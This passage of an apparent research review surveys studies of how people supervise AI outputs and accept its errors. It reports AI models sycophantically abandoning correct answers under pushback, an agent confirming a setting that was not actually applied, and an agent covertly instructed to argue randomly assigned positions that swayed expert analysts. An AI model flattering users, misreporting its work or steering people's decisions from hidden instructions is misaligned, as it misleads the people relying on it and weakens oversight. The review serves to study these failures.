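The instruction against comments makes this a harsh test, but working software often includes a similar instruction. The translator's program may well tell the model to return only the Polish text, so the model can't point out that the English looks wrong. But the figures probably overstate how often a model would leave an error uncorrected in a single request. Chen and colleagues tried up to ten task wordings per premise, and the median number of attempts before a model went along with the error ranged from one to four. A premise therefore seems to count as uncorrected even if the model objected to some wordings.

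Two kinds of evidence support the "knowing" in the title. The stronger is that the model corrected the same claim when it stood alone. The other is that Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, assigned closely correlated probabilities to the words of the false claim in both settings. This is weaker evidence because the same words would tend to have similar probabilities in any two settings. When explicitly told to check facts, Qwen3.5-9B corrected only a fifth of the 134 premises it had previously let through.

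### When the supervisor corrects a right answer

A supervisor may also object to a correct sentence. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy *sycophancy*. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from a right answer to a wrong one regressive, and a change from wrong to right progressive. Its scripted objections range from a plain statement that the answer is incorrect to a claim of expertise or an invented journal article.

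Even an objection without any content can change a model's answer. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of one sycophancy test, earlier researchers found that asking "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of classifications across ten models and seven tasks. Some of those changes may have been improvements. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) isolates harmful changes by using only exam questions that a model answers correctly both before and after the options change places. Under pushback with no content, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 38.6% of these answers, Mistral-7B 10.7% and Gemma-2-9B 0.8%. These models are small and fairly old, but the wide range suggests that one model's behaviour is a poor guide to another's.

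Larger models also vary in how they respond to pushback. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with eleven frontier models about 760,000 times. They ran each conversation with a scripted line of pushback and again without it, to discount changes that would have happened anyway. The models that gave way most when the user asserted the opposite answer were not generally the ones that gave way most when the user challenged the answer without offering another. Under pressure, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without writing out any working.

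Whether it helps to challenge a model therefore depends on which answers the supervisor challenges. Let *w* be the share of challenged answers that were wrong, *P* the chance that a challenge turns a wrong answer into a right one, and *R* the chance that it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Challenging improves the work only if

*wP* > (1 − *w*)*R*.

Suppose *P* and *R* are both 40%. If the translator asks "are you sure?" about 100 sentences, 10 of which are wrong, she gains 4 correct sentences and loses 36. She breaks even only if half of the sentences she challenges are wrong, so the question helps only if she is already fairly good at spotting errors. Running the translation again would probably repeat the mistake for a word like "tea".

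Developers could train models to resist supervisors' wrong corrections, but the models still need to accept right ones. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a model not to give up right answers when the user offers no new information can weaken its ability to correct wrong answers when the user supplies relevant evidence.

### Slips that a team of agents caught

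Models sometimes catch their supervisors' mistakes. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) describe three experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory, where a single scientist directed a team of AI agents for more than 50 active hours. The agents aimed an intense X-ray beam at thin films of nanoparticles, analysed the results and chose where to measure next.

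The scientist gave the agents the wrong data folder, and the lead agent noticed and corrected it. It also noticed that a value of *q* (a position in the scattering pattern) was off by a factor of ten. On another occasion the scientist gave an inaccurate distance between the sample and the detector, and in the third experiment said that no data had been collected yet when some already had.

The agents could check these slips against an outside reference by opening files and analysing measurements. Files on disk showed that data existed, and a calibration measurement on a standard material showed that the distance was wrong. They could probably detect the wrong folder and *q* value in a similar way, since a wrong folder holds the wrong files and a tenfold error in *q* points to a part of the pattern far from the feature in question. Going along with the mistake would also have spoiled their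 next step. By contrast, a model that accepts a false premise when summarising a speech can still produce a summary that reads as well as any other.

The scientist caught other errors only by looking at the results. In one case the scientist wanted measurements as close together as 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was in place. The scientist then saw on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, because the program was not applying the setting properly. The scientist also noticed that the measurements had moved towards the wrong one of two crystal structures.

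Luthra and colleagues reconstructed these corrections from transcripts, and language models did most of the labelling. Like the translator's count of corrections, this audit can't give a catch rate for either the agents or the scientist. It also covers only one scientist at one instrument. Most of the scientist's recorded errors were slips, misread status or poor estimates. A badly chosen research question would have been much harder to expose, because no file on disk could have shown that it was a bad choice.

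### How documents degrade over repeated edits

Errors can also build up when every instruction is clear and correct. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. They chose edits that a second instruction could reverse, so that an expert would not have to write out the correct result of every edit.

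In the accounting example, the model splits a ledger into files by type of expense. A new session, with no memory of the first, receives those files and an instruction to merge them in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. A program written for each field scores the result against the original, ignoring differences that don't affect the meaning. In a recipe, 0.2 kg of butter counts as equal to 200 g, but 800 g lowers the score. Each round trip takes two edits, so ten make a sequence of 20.

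The table gives the average share of content preserved and the share of sequences that lost 10 points or more in at least one round trip.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Sequences with a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
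| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

A supervisor could not have relied on a short trial to choose a model for a long job. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two edits but were almost 16 points apart after 20. Results also depended heavily on the field. Python code was the only one of the 52 fields in which most models preserved at least 98% of the content.

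These losses came mostly in large drops, unlike the small steps of drifted output. Laban and colleagues attribute about 80% of the total loss to occasional round trips that each lost at least 10 points. In many other rounds the models returned the document almost intact. A supervisor might notice one large error more easily than dozens of small ones. But she might also see a long run of clean edits first, and Lijo's model predicts that a reviewer who believes errors are rare will check less. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it, which leaves no gap for a supervisor to notice.

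Early errors tend to persist. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that most current designs have limited ability to detect and undo a wrong intermediate result deep into a task, so later steps build on it. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, some edits failed because an earlier edit had removed the material they needed.

GPT 5.4 also did worse when it had more material to handle. After 20 edits, it preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but only 59.9% of documents ten times as long. Its average score rose from 71.5% to 77.8% when the researchers removed related files that the task didn't require. A supervisor worried about giving a model too little reference material could therefore make its work worse by adding files it doesn't need.

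The score measures how much content survives and is a poor guide to whether an edit was good. A model that barely changes the ledger has little to undo and scores well. Laban and colleagues had another model check a sample of steps. It classed about 94% as genuine attempts, although in one step in six the tested model had carried out only part of the instruction. The method also can't show which half of a round trip caused an error. It excludes changes that have no exact reverse, such as a rewrite in a different style, so it could not detect the translator's "drink plenty of water" turning into "it is recommended that fluids be consumed".

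In Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the researchers later cautioned that the benchmark does not measure task completion or user satisfaction, and that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checking steps and specialised tools. In the original experiment, basic tools for editing files and running code made results slightly worse, lowering GPT 5.4's score from 71.5% to 68.3%. *DocOps* (2026) tested agents with several sets of tools on 210 document-editing tasks, and their performance also fell substantially when they had to keep track of more steps. Better tools may help, but the problem isn't confined to one simple set-up. Newer models probably lose less, since the GPT models in Laban and colleagues' test improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months.

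### How accumulated text shifts a model's answers

Each edit in that experiment began in a fresh session. In ordinary use, text often stays in the conversation and can influence later answers, even if nobody intends it to. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked the question again.

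After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases. Grok 4 changed its answers to 27.2% of political questions after reading long texts from the opposing side, but only 10.8% after researching a topic through web searches. These shifts are not necessarily errors, because the debates were deliberate attempts to persuade, and a good argument should be able to change an answer about a moral dilemma. The translator's archive is more like the reading task, because text piles up without anyone arguing for a position. The experiment did not test whether old leaflets affect a model's wording in the same way.

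Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool or an action implied a position. After doing research, GPT-5 changed its stated position in only 1.7% of cases but its choice of action in 9.9%. The two measures used different tasks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, supervisors should not rely on a model's stated opinions to judge whether a long conversation has changed its behaviour.

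### Models in place of people

Most of these tests rely on an answer key or a comparison program, which a supervisor doesn't have when she reads a draft. When a model loses a quarter of a document over 20 edits, the test can't show whether a person would have missed the damage or stopped the work after the second edit. Finding that out requires experiments with people.

The evidence for using another model as the supervisor is poor, although it would be cheaper. Laban and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 to compare original and returned documents. In cases where length did not reveal the damage, its ratings correlated only moderately (0.47) with the scores from the specialised programs. Models used as judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because they still resembled the originals on the surface.

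Bean and colleagues also used models in place of human participants to play the patients in their medical scenarios. The simulated patients got better results than the human participants and did not reproduce the variation among them. Across the scenarios, the simulated patients' scores were only weakly correlated with those of real people.

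## Experiments with a known right answer: how often people accept errors

In experiments on people who work with AI, the experimenter knows which of the AI's answers are wrong and counts how many of the wrong answers people accept. A comparison group usually answers the same questions without the AI, because people would get some of them wrong anyway. A hospital could use a similar method to measure what share of errors its translator catches. A pharmacist who reads Polish would find every error in a set of drafts, and the translator would then check the same drafts without seeing the pharmacist's notes.

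Some experimenters use errors that a model made on its own. Others write the wrong advice themselves or instruct a model to argue for it. This lets them decide when errors occur, but the errors may be unlike those a supervisor meets at work. Neither method covers judgement calls with no right answer, such as whether a leaflet sounds friendly enough.

### Accuracy on the questions the model gets wrong

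In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The questions resembled work that supervisors of AI do, such as checking facts, spotting lies in a model's answers and deciding whether an agent's plan is dangerous. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

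In one condition, people worked alone. In another, they saw up to three possible answers from the model Sonnet, each with a short reason. In the third, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it had high confidence in, and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy was similar, at 62.5% alone, 61.7% with Sonnet's possible answers and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions.

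Shi and colleagues then separated the questions by whether the model answered them correctly on its own. If *H* is 1 when the group is right and *A* is 1 when the model is right, the two conditional accuracies are

*q*₀ = Pr(*H* = 1 | *A* = 0) and *q*₁ = Pr(*H* = 1 | *A* = 1).

The first, *q*₀, is accuracy on questions the model gets wrong, which is close to what a supervisor's catch rate measures. The second, *q*₁, is accuracy on questions the model gets right. The table's rounded values for *q*₁ follow from the other published figures.

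| Condition | *q*₀ (model wrong) | *q*₁ (model right) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, on questions sorted by Sonnet's answers | 36.7% | about 76% |
| With Sonnet's candidates | 20.6% | about 84% |
| Alone, on questions sorted by Gemini's answers | 36.2% | about 78% |
| With Gemini's subtasks | 21.8% | about 89% |

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions. The groups that saw its candidates were about 7 points more accurate on those questions than the groups that did not. On the rest they were 16 points less accurate, reaching the right answer little more than half as often. These differences nearly cancelled out, so someone who compared only overall accuracy would conclude that the help made no difference.

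Offering people alternatives did not protect them from a model's wrong first choice. In a set of questions about detecting lies, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on its list was right, people choosing from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. They could not see how Sonnet had ranked the candidates, and would have done better by choosing at random. With Gemini, people had less to do than the design intended. On one dataset, Gemini answered 96% of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

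Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational and do not claim that the assistance caused the differences. They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records do not establish that they assigned people at random. They counted a question as one the model got wrong if the model failed it when working alone, but the advice people saw was not always the answer the model gave alone. On one dataset, a program initially discarded about a quarter of the unassisted answers because of their format. This error produced most of the apparent advantage of Gemini's subtasks until the researchers corrected it. Still, *q*₀ fell by a similar amount with two different models and two kinds of help.

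People working alone also gave a more useful second opinion than another model did. Their errors had a correlation of 0.41 with a model's errors, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors. The higher correlation between models fits Wu and Xiao's finding that different models often make the same mistakes. After people saw a model's suggestions, their errors overlapped more with its errors, and they lost some of that advantage.

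### When a wrong answer replaces "I don't know"

A translator who is unsure about "tea" can put a question mark beside it, which records her doubt, and ask the pharmacist instead of accepting or correcting it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still admit ignorance when an AI offers them an answer.

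In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that rarely appear in online text, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. In experiments 1a, 1b, 2 and 3, people with access to the AI could choose whether to consult it. In experiment 4, its answer appeared automatically. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

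| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Without payment, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly on their own and 9.2% with the AI. Experiment 2 also measured confidence, which rose on average from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale.

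Under the payment rule, answering makes sense only if the chance of being right is above one half. In experiment 3, paid participants with the AI answered 92% of the questions and got 16% right, which works out to a loss of about six cents per question. Those without it lost about half a cent per question. Payment reduced the average number of questions on which people consulted the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and raised their right answers from 11% to 16%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of payment on "I don't know" answers, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments with payment. They conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement rather than their ability to do so.

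They also argue that relying on the advice can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was almost always wrong. But the participants did not know it was wrong. Several newer models often answered these questions correctly, apart from the hardest one, so it was fairly reasonable to expect an AI to know the colour of a football uniform.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting answer comes to mind quickly but is wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot, and did so on more than half of the questions. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. In the first of three experiments, participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was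 wrong.

Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of working out an answer. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person still directs the work but might, for example, use a calculator for one step. Using the chatbot raised people's confidence even after errors. The pattern persisted under time pressure and when people received payment with feedback on each question. It was stronger among people who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on fluid intelligence.

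Someone who deferred to the chatbot for good reasons would produce the same pattern of accuracy, so the accuracy figures alone do not show that people surrendered their judgment. If people always gained 25 points when the chatbot was right and lost 15 when it was wrong, whatever its overall accuracy, then access to it would help on average as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time. A person could be more accurate overall with the chatbot and still accept many errors they would have avoided without it.

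### A bad track record that people could not see

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments that tested whether people stop deferring to an adviser that keeps getting things wrong. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, half of them about physics, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser.

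In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. The first two experiments also had a group for whom it was right half the time. In the fifth conversation, it argued against the participant's original answer. The table shows how many people switched to its answer.

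| Experiment and final question | Told the right answers | Adviser previously always right | Adviser previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low confidence | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2: low confidence | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3: right, with high confidence | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3: right, with high confidence | No | 38% | 48% |

When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they relied much less on the adviser that had been wrong. Without this feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference to how much they relied on it. The 10-point gap in the last row could easily be due to chance.

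The third experiment is the more demanding test because each participant had answered the final question correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, before the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Almost half of the participants without feedback gave up their correct answer, even though the adviser had been wrong in all four earlier conversations.

In the earlier conversations of that experiment, participants without feedback who disagreed with the adviser switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. So they resisted many false claims, but this did not make them more sceptical of the adviser in the final conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Similarly, a translator could correct "every day" to "every other day" and then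 read the next leaflet no more carefully than before.

Even people with a low opinion of the adviser sometimes followed it. In the first experiment, people whose adviser had always been wrong rated their likelihood of taking its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet 61% of them had just switched to its answer. A supervisor saying they do not trust a model is therefore weak evidence that they are checking its work.

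The adviser's arguments mattered more than the fact that it was an AI. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a message from "the LLM Assistant" that named an answer without giving reasons. It changed the final answers of 17% of them, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. In the fourth experiment, participants agreed with GPT-5 in 83% of conversations and with human advisers in 65%. The human advisers were other participants, who often knew little about the topic, so this gap partly reflects the quality of their explanations.

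An AI instructed to persuade probably defends a mistake more strongly than one that simply makes a mistake in a draft translation. The participants in the first three experiments were students who were not paid for accuracy, and each had only five short conversations. Knowledge of the subject did not seem to protect them, since people who rated themselves as more expert were no harder to persuade. People who liked effortful thinking were a little harder to persuade.

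### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Some earlier experiments suggested that people could supervise models well. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could question a language model did better on difficult questions than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed 399 attempts from that study to answer questions with the model's help on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. People were most often right when they sent the model no messages. On average, they sent 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one.

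Recchia and colleagues suspect that part of the original success came from a simple strategy of answering the questions people knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and a person knows 40 of the answers. If she guesses the rest, she will score about 55. The model scores 75, with its 25 errors spread evenly over the questions. If she copies the model's answers to the 60 questions she doesn't know, she will score 85, which is higher than either would score alone. But she will not have caught any of the 15 errors among the answers she copied. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors is likely to be on questions she can't answer, so the strategy will correct fewer of them.

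The message counts are only suggestive, because a hard question could cause both a longer conversation and a wrong answer. The pattern also did not appear in a second task, with questions about stories too long for participants to read in the time allowed. Recchia and colleagues think this is because few people would already have known the answers.

Their own main experiment gave people much more time. They recruited 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each option, read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always correct, and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online without using AI, for about 20 minutes per question or 16 hours in total, and gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also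 received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The participants' final answers were right on 74% without the list of GPT-4's suggestions and 73% with it, so on average they would have done about as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer. Their research moved them further towards GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although less than when it was right. On the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

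Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. One participant explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Finding no such information justifies more confidence only if the search would probably have exposed an error. Suppose 75% of a model's answers are right and a search exposes 80% of the wrong ones without casting doubt on any right ones. An answer that survives the search is then about 94% likely to be right. If the search exposes only 10% of the wrong ones, the figure is about 77%, so 20 minutes of reading should hardly raise anyone's confidence.

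Everyone in the experiment saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research, so we can't tell how they would have done if they had researched first. Many of these questions may also have been impossible for anyone without training to settle in 20 minutes, whatever they believed at the start.

### A heart-sound aid that got worse

People in the experiments with feedback were told that the AI was failing, but a supervisor at work may have to notice it alone. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper describes the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

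The researchers told them that the AI aid had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. They then edited its recommendations to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. During the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound came from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

Half of the participants saw the aid's recommendation before hearing each recording. The other half classified each recording first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers expected judging first to help people override bad advice. Other experiments have tried this precaution on other tasks.

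Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The recordings had not become harder. Schlicker and colleagues had tested them beforehand to make the blocks similar in difficulty, and people's answers before seeing any advice did not get significantly worse. In the first block, human supervision also made a good system slightly worse, since people with the aid were less accurate than the aid alone.

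The aid had been wrong ten times in a row, but only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, unprompted, that it had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything about the system had changed, 18 of the 48 reported a decline.

Judging first did not help. In the last block, participants who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely, so the true difference could easily be smaller or absent, but the result does not support the researchers' prediction.

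There were only two possible answers, and in the last block the aid was always wrong, so its answer differed from a participant's only when the participant was right. Anyone who judged first and then switched to the aid's answer in that block replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

The confidence ratings suggest why they did so. As the aid got worse, people who judged first became less confident in their own answers before they lost trust in the aid, although their unaided accuracy had not declined. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that repeated disagreement with a system they believed to be 96% accurate made people doubt themselves. If so, this is a clear case of self-concealing miscalibration, because the disagreements that should have exposed the aid's decline instead weakened people's confidence in the judgement they needed to detect it.

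The experiment has some artificial features. The aid always declined in the same order and very quickly, and the mismatched picture in the last block may have contributed to the errors. A real fault might affect only some patients, which would make it harder to notice.

### Why people let the errors through

Lack of knowledge is the most natural explanation for the results of Recchia and colleagues, whose participants worked hard and still did no better than GPT-4. That explanation fits the last block of the heart-sound experiment less well, because people gave up right answers they had just reached themselves. Some of those answers were probably guesses, however, since a guess between two options has an even chance of being right.

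Knowledge offers some protection against wrong suggestions. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestions were right, the least and most experienced groups were almost equally accurate, at 79.7% and 82.3%. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% and 45.5%, so even the most experienced group was wrong in more than half of these cases. A hospital that checked its radiologists only on cases the AI got right would hardly see the difference in skill.

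If people accept errors because they stop checking too early (satisficing), they should do better when mistakes have worse consequences for them. They did only slightly better when Marcoccia and colleagues paid them for accuracy. Satisficing also doesn't easily explain why people in the heart-sound experiment changed answers they had already worked out, since keeping them would have taken no more effort. None of these experiments tests satisficing well. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked for the answer elsewhere, and the payments were small. Shi and colleagues recorded how long people took and found that large increases in time did not consistently improve accuracy.

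The third experiment by Jones and colleagues best separates deference from lack of knowledge. All participants had first answered the final question correctly, and the researchers randomly chose who would receive feedback on the four earlier questions. Participants could use this feedback to judge the adviser, but it did not reveal the answer to the final question. Among people whose adviser had always been wrong, feedback reduced switching away from the correct answer from 48% to 21%. Many of those who switched without feedback therefore seem to have still regarded the AI as the better source. The experiment does not fully separate deference from satisficing, because people who learn that an adviser is unreliable may also think harder about its arguments.

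Their deference may have been reasonable. Across the four experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People whose confidence is this unreliable have good reason to listen to an AI that is usually right, but without feedback they can't tell whether the AI they are using is.

### Whether the questions were unusually hard

Experimenters need model errors to study, so they tend to choose questions that produce many. Marcoccia and colleagues picked questions about film details because the model would get them wrong. Shi and colleagues rejected sets of questions on which a test model scored 70% or more. These results therefore don't measure the share of errors that people accept at work.

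The effect on overall accuracy is especially hard to generalize. If Sonnet's candidates changed *q*₀ and *q*₁ by the same amounts for a model that was right 95% of the time, people's overall accuracy would rise by about six points instead of falling by one. Even then, people would correct fewer of the model's remaining errors than they would have alone.

The same questions appeared in both conditions, so their difficulty does not explain the drop in *q*₀. People working alone already found the questions that Sonnet got wrong much harder than the others, and the candidates lowered their accuracy further. Parts of the objection also do not apply to the other experiments. Recchia and colleagues used errors that GPT-4 had made by itself, and in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, each participant had found the final question easy enough to answer correctly with great confidence.

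It is less clear what happens when errors are rare, because the AI was wrong on at least a quarter of the questions in most of these experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that "I don't know" answers might remain more common when the advice is usually right. Lijo's model predicts that people check less when they believe errors are rarer, so they could catch a smaller share of errors at work than in the laboratory. They could also catch a larger share, because a professional translator knows far more about Polish than the freelancers knew about Lojban.

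Testing how people handle rarer errors would take much longer. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, each participant saw 12 wrong answers in 48 questions. If GPT-4 had been wrong only 2% of the time, each participant would have needed 600 questions to see as many wrong answers, and about 200 hours to research them.

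## Experiments without a single right answer: how the model's proposal sets the result

A pharmacist who reads Polish could mark every mistranslation in the wound-care leaflet, but could not settle whether the warning about fever belongs at the top. Some nurses would put it first because a fever is urgent, while others would start with changing the dressing because every patient has to do that. If the translator keeps the model's order, nobody can point to an error. She may have agreed with it or never considered another.

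Experimenters get round this by choosing the model's proposal at random. Half of a group of translators would receive a draft with the warning first, and half a draft with the warning last. If they relied only on their own judgement, the warning would come first about equally often in both halves. The pull of the draft is therefore

Pr(warning first | draft puts it first) − Pr(warning first | draft puts it last),

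which is 0 if the draft has no influence and 1 if everyone keeps the order they received. This measures a group, and can't show whether any one translator would have chosen differently.

### Coin flips in a farm evaluation

People usually assume that when experts hand work to an AI agent, the agent runs the numbers and the expert still makes the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). The paper it summarizes, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this assumption on 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of statistics to estimate what effect something had. The participants used Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent.

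Each analyst evaluated an advisory service that a fictional farming cooperative offered to its members. The board would expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3–4% and otherwise end it, but had not said how to measure productivity. To reach an estimate, the analysts had to make four choices, each between two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the share of analysts who chose the option their agent favoured.

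| Choice | Options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or by production | 90% |
| Comparison | Change over time in enrolled and other farms, or a direct comparison adjusted for other differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or the full membership | 81% |

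Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points. For example, suppose one of ten farms produces as much as the other nine together. It gains 7% from the advice, and the others gain 1% each. The average gain per farm is 1.6%, which would end the service, but weighting the farms by production gives 4%, which would expand it.

For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions, hidden from the analysts, to bring up the choice unprompted and make the strongest honest case for that option. It could not invent data or hide results, and it could change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts suspected that someone had set the agent's position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial.

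Overall, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. By the formula above, the agent's pull was 72 percentage points, which is consistent with the 86%. If 72% of choices follow the agent's argument and the other 28% stay the same whatever it argues, the coin flip matches half of that 28% by chance, which adds 14 points and brings the total to 86%.

Many of the analysts probably had no view to give up. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its position first in 77% of the decisions, and that in 39% the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. In 38 cases the analyst had already expressed a preference, but these analysts still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. One had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background and writing a plan. The agent recommended changing two of the choices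 in it, and the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation". A good argument can be a reason to switch, but the agent would have argued just as readily for the analyst's original choice if the coin had landed the other way.

Experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report. With 50 participants, the study could have detected only a large difference. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. Someone who had evaluated farm programmes for a decade might have started with firmer views.

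*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) gives some grounds for expecting that. The researchers watched 20 professionals think aloud while doing a data-science hiring assessment with an agent. Those who delegated more work to the agent got further through the assessment, but their solutions were invalid more often. Experts tended to break the task into parts and check the agent's output closely, and so finished less. In that assessment, however, solutions could be identified as invalid. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, argues that noticing a wrong suggestion and noticing that one's whole sense of a problem has shifted are different skills, and that an expert may have only the first.

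### From the four choices to the recommendation

A fifth coin flip decided whether the agent would favour expanding the service or ending it. Among analysts whose agent favoured expansion, 54% recommended it, compared with 36% of those whose agent opposed it. In the planned analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated the effect at 17 points. If the agent had no influence, chance would still produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, so the result is inconclusive. They also tested whether the agent could lead people to recommend something that contradicted their own estimate. That effect was 23 points and equally inconclusive.

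The weaker effect at this stage makes sense because the board had set a threshold, so analysts had little left to decide once they had an estimate. The agent could still influence the recommendation through the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for those choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

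The 82% needs some caution because it comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers did not commit to beforehand, and because a prediction rule fitted to so few people can seem accurate by luck. Four coin flips have 16 possible combinations, so there are only about three analysts for each. A rule that predicted the most common recommendation for each combination would be right about three-quarters of the time on the same analysts, even if the coin flips had no effect. A less flexible rule, such as one that counts how many of the four options tend to raise the estimate, would gain much less from luck.

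However, the coin flips were random, so differences in the analysts' skill or opinions probably don't explain the result. The choices also lead to the recommendation mostly by arithmetic, since they move the estimate and the board compares the estimate with a fixed number. The agent therefore probably influenced many recommendations this way, but the exact percentage is uncertain. The researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants had started, which matters more for the borderline results than for an effect of 72 points.

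### How the analysts explained their choices

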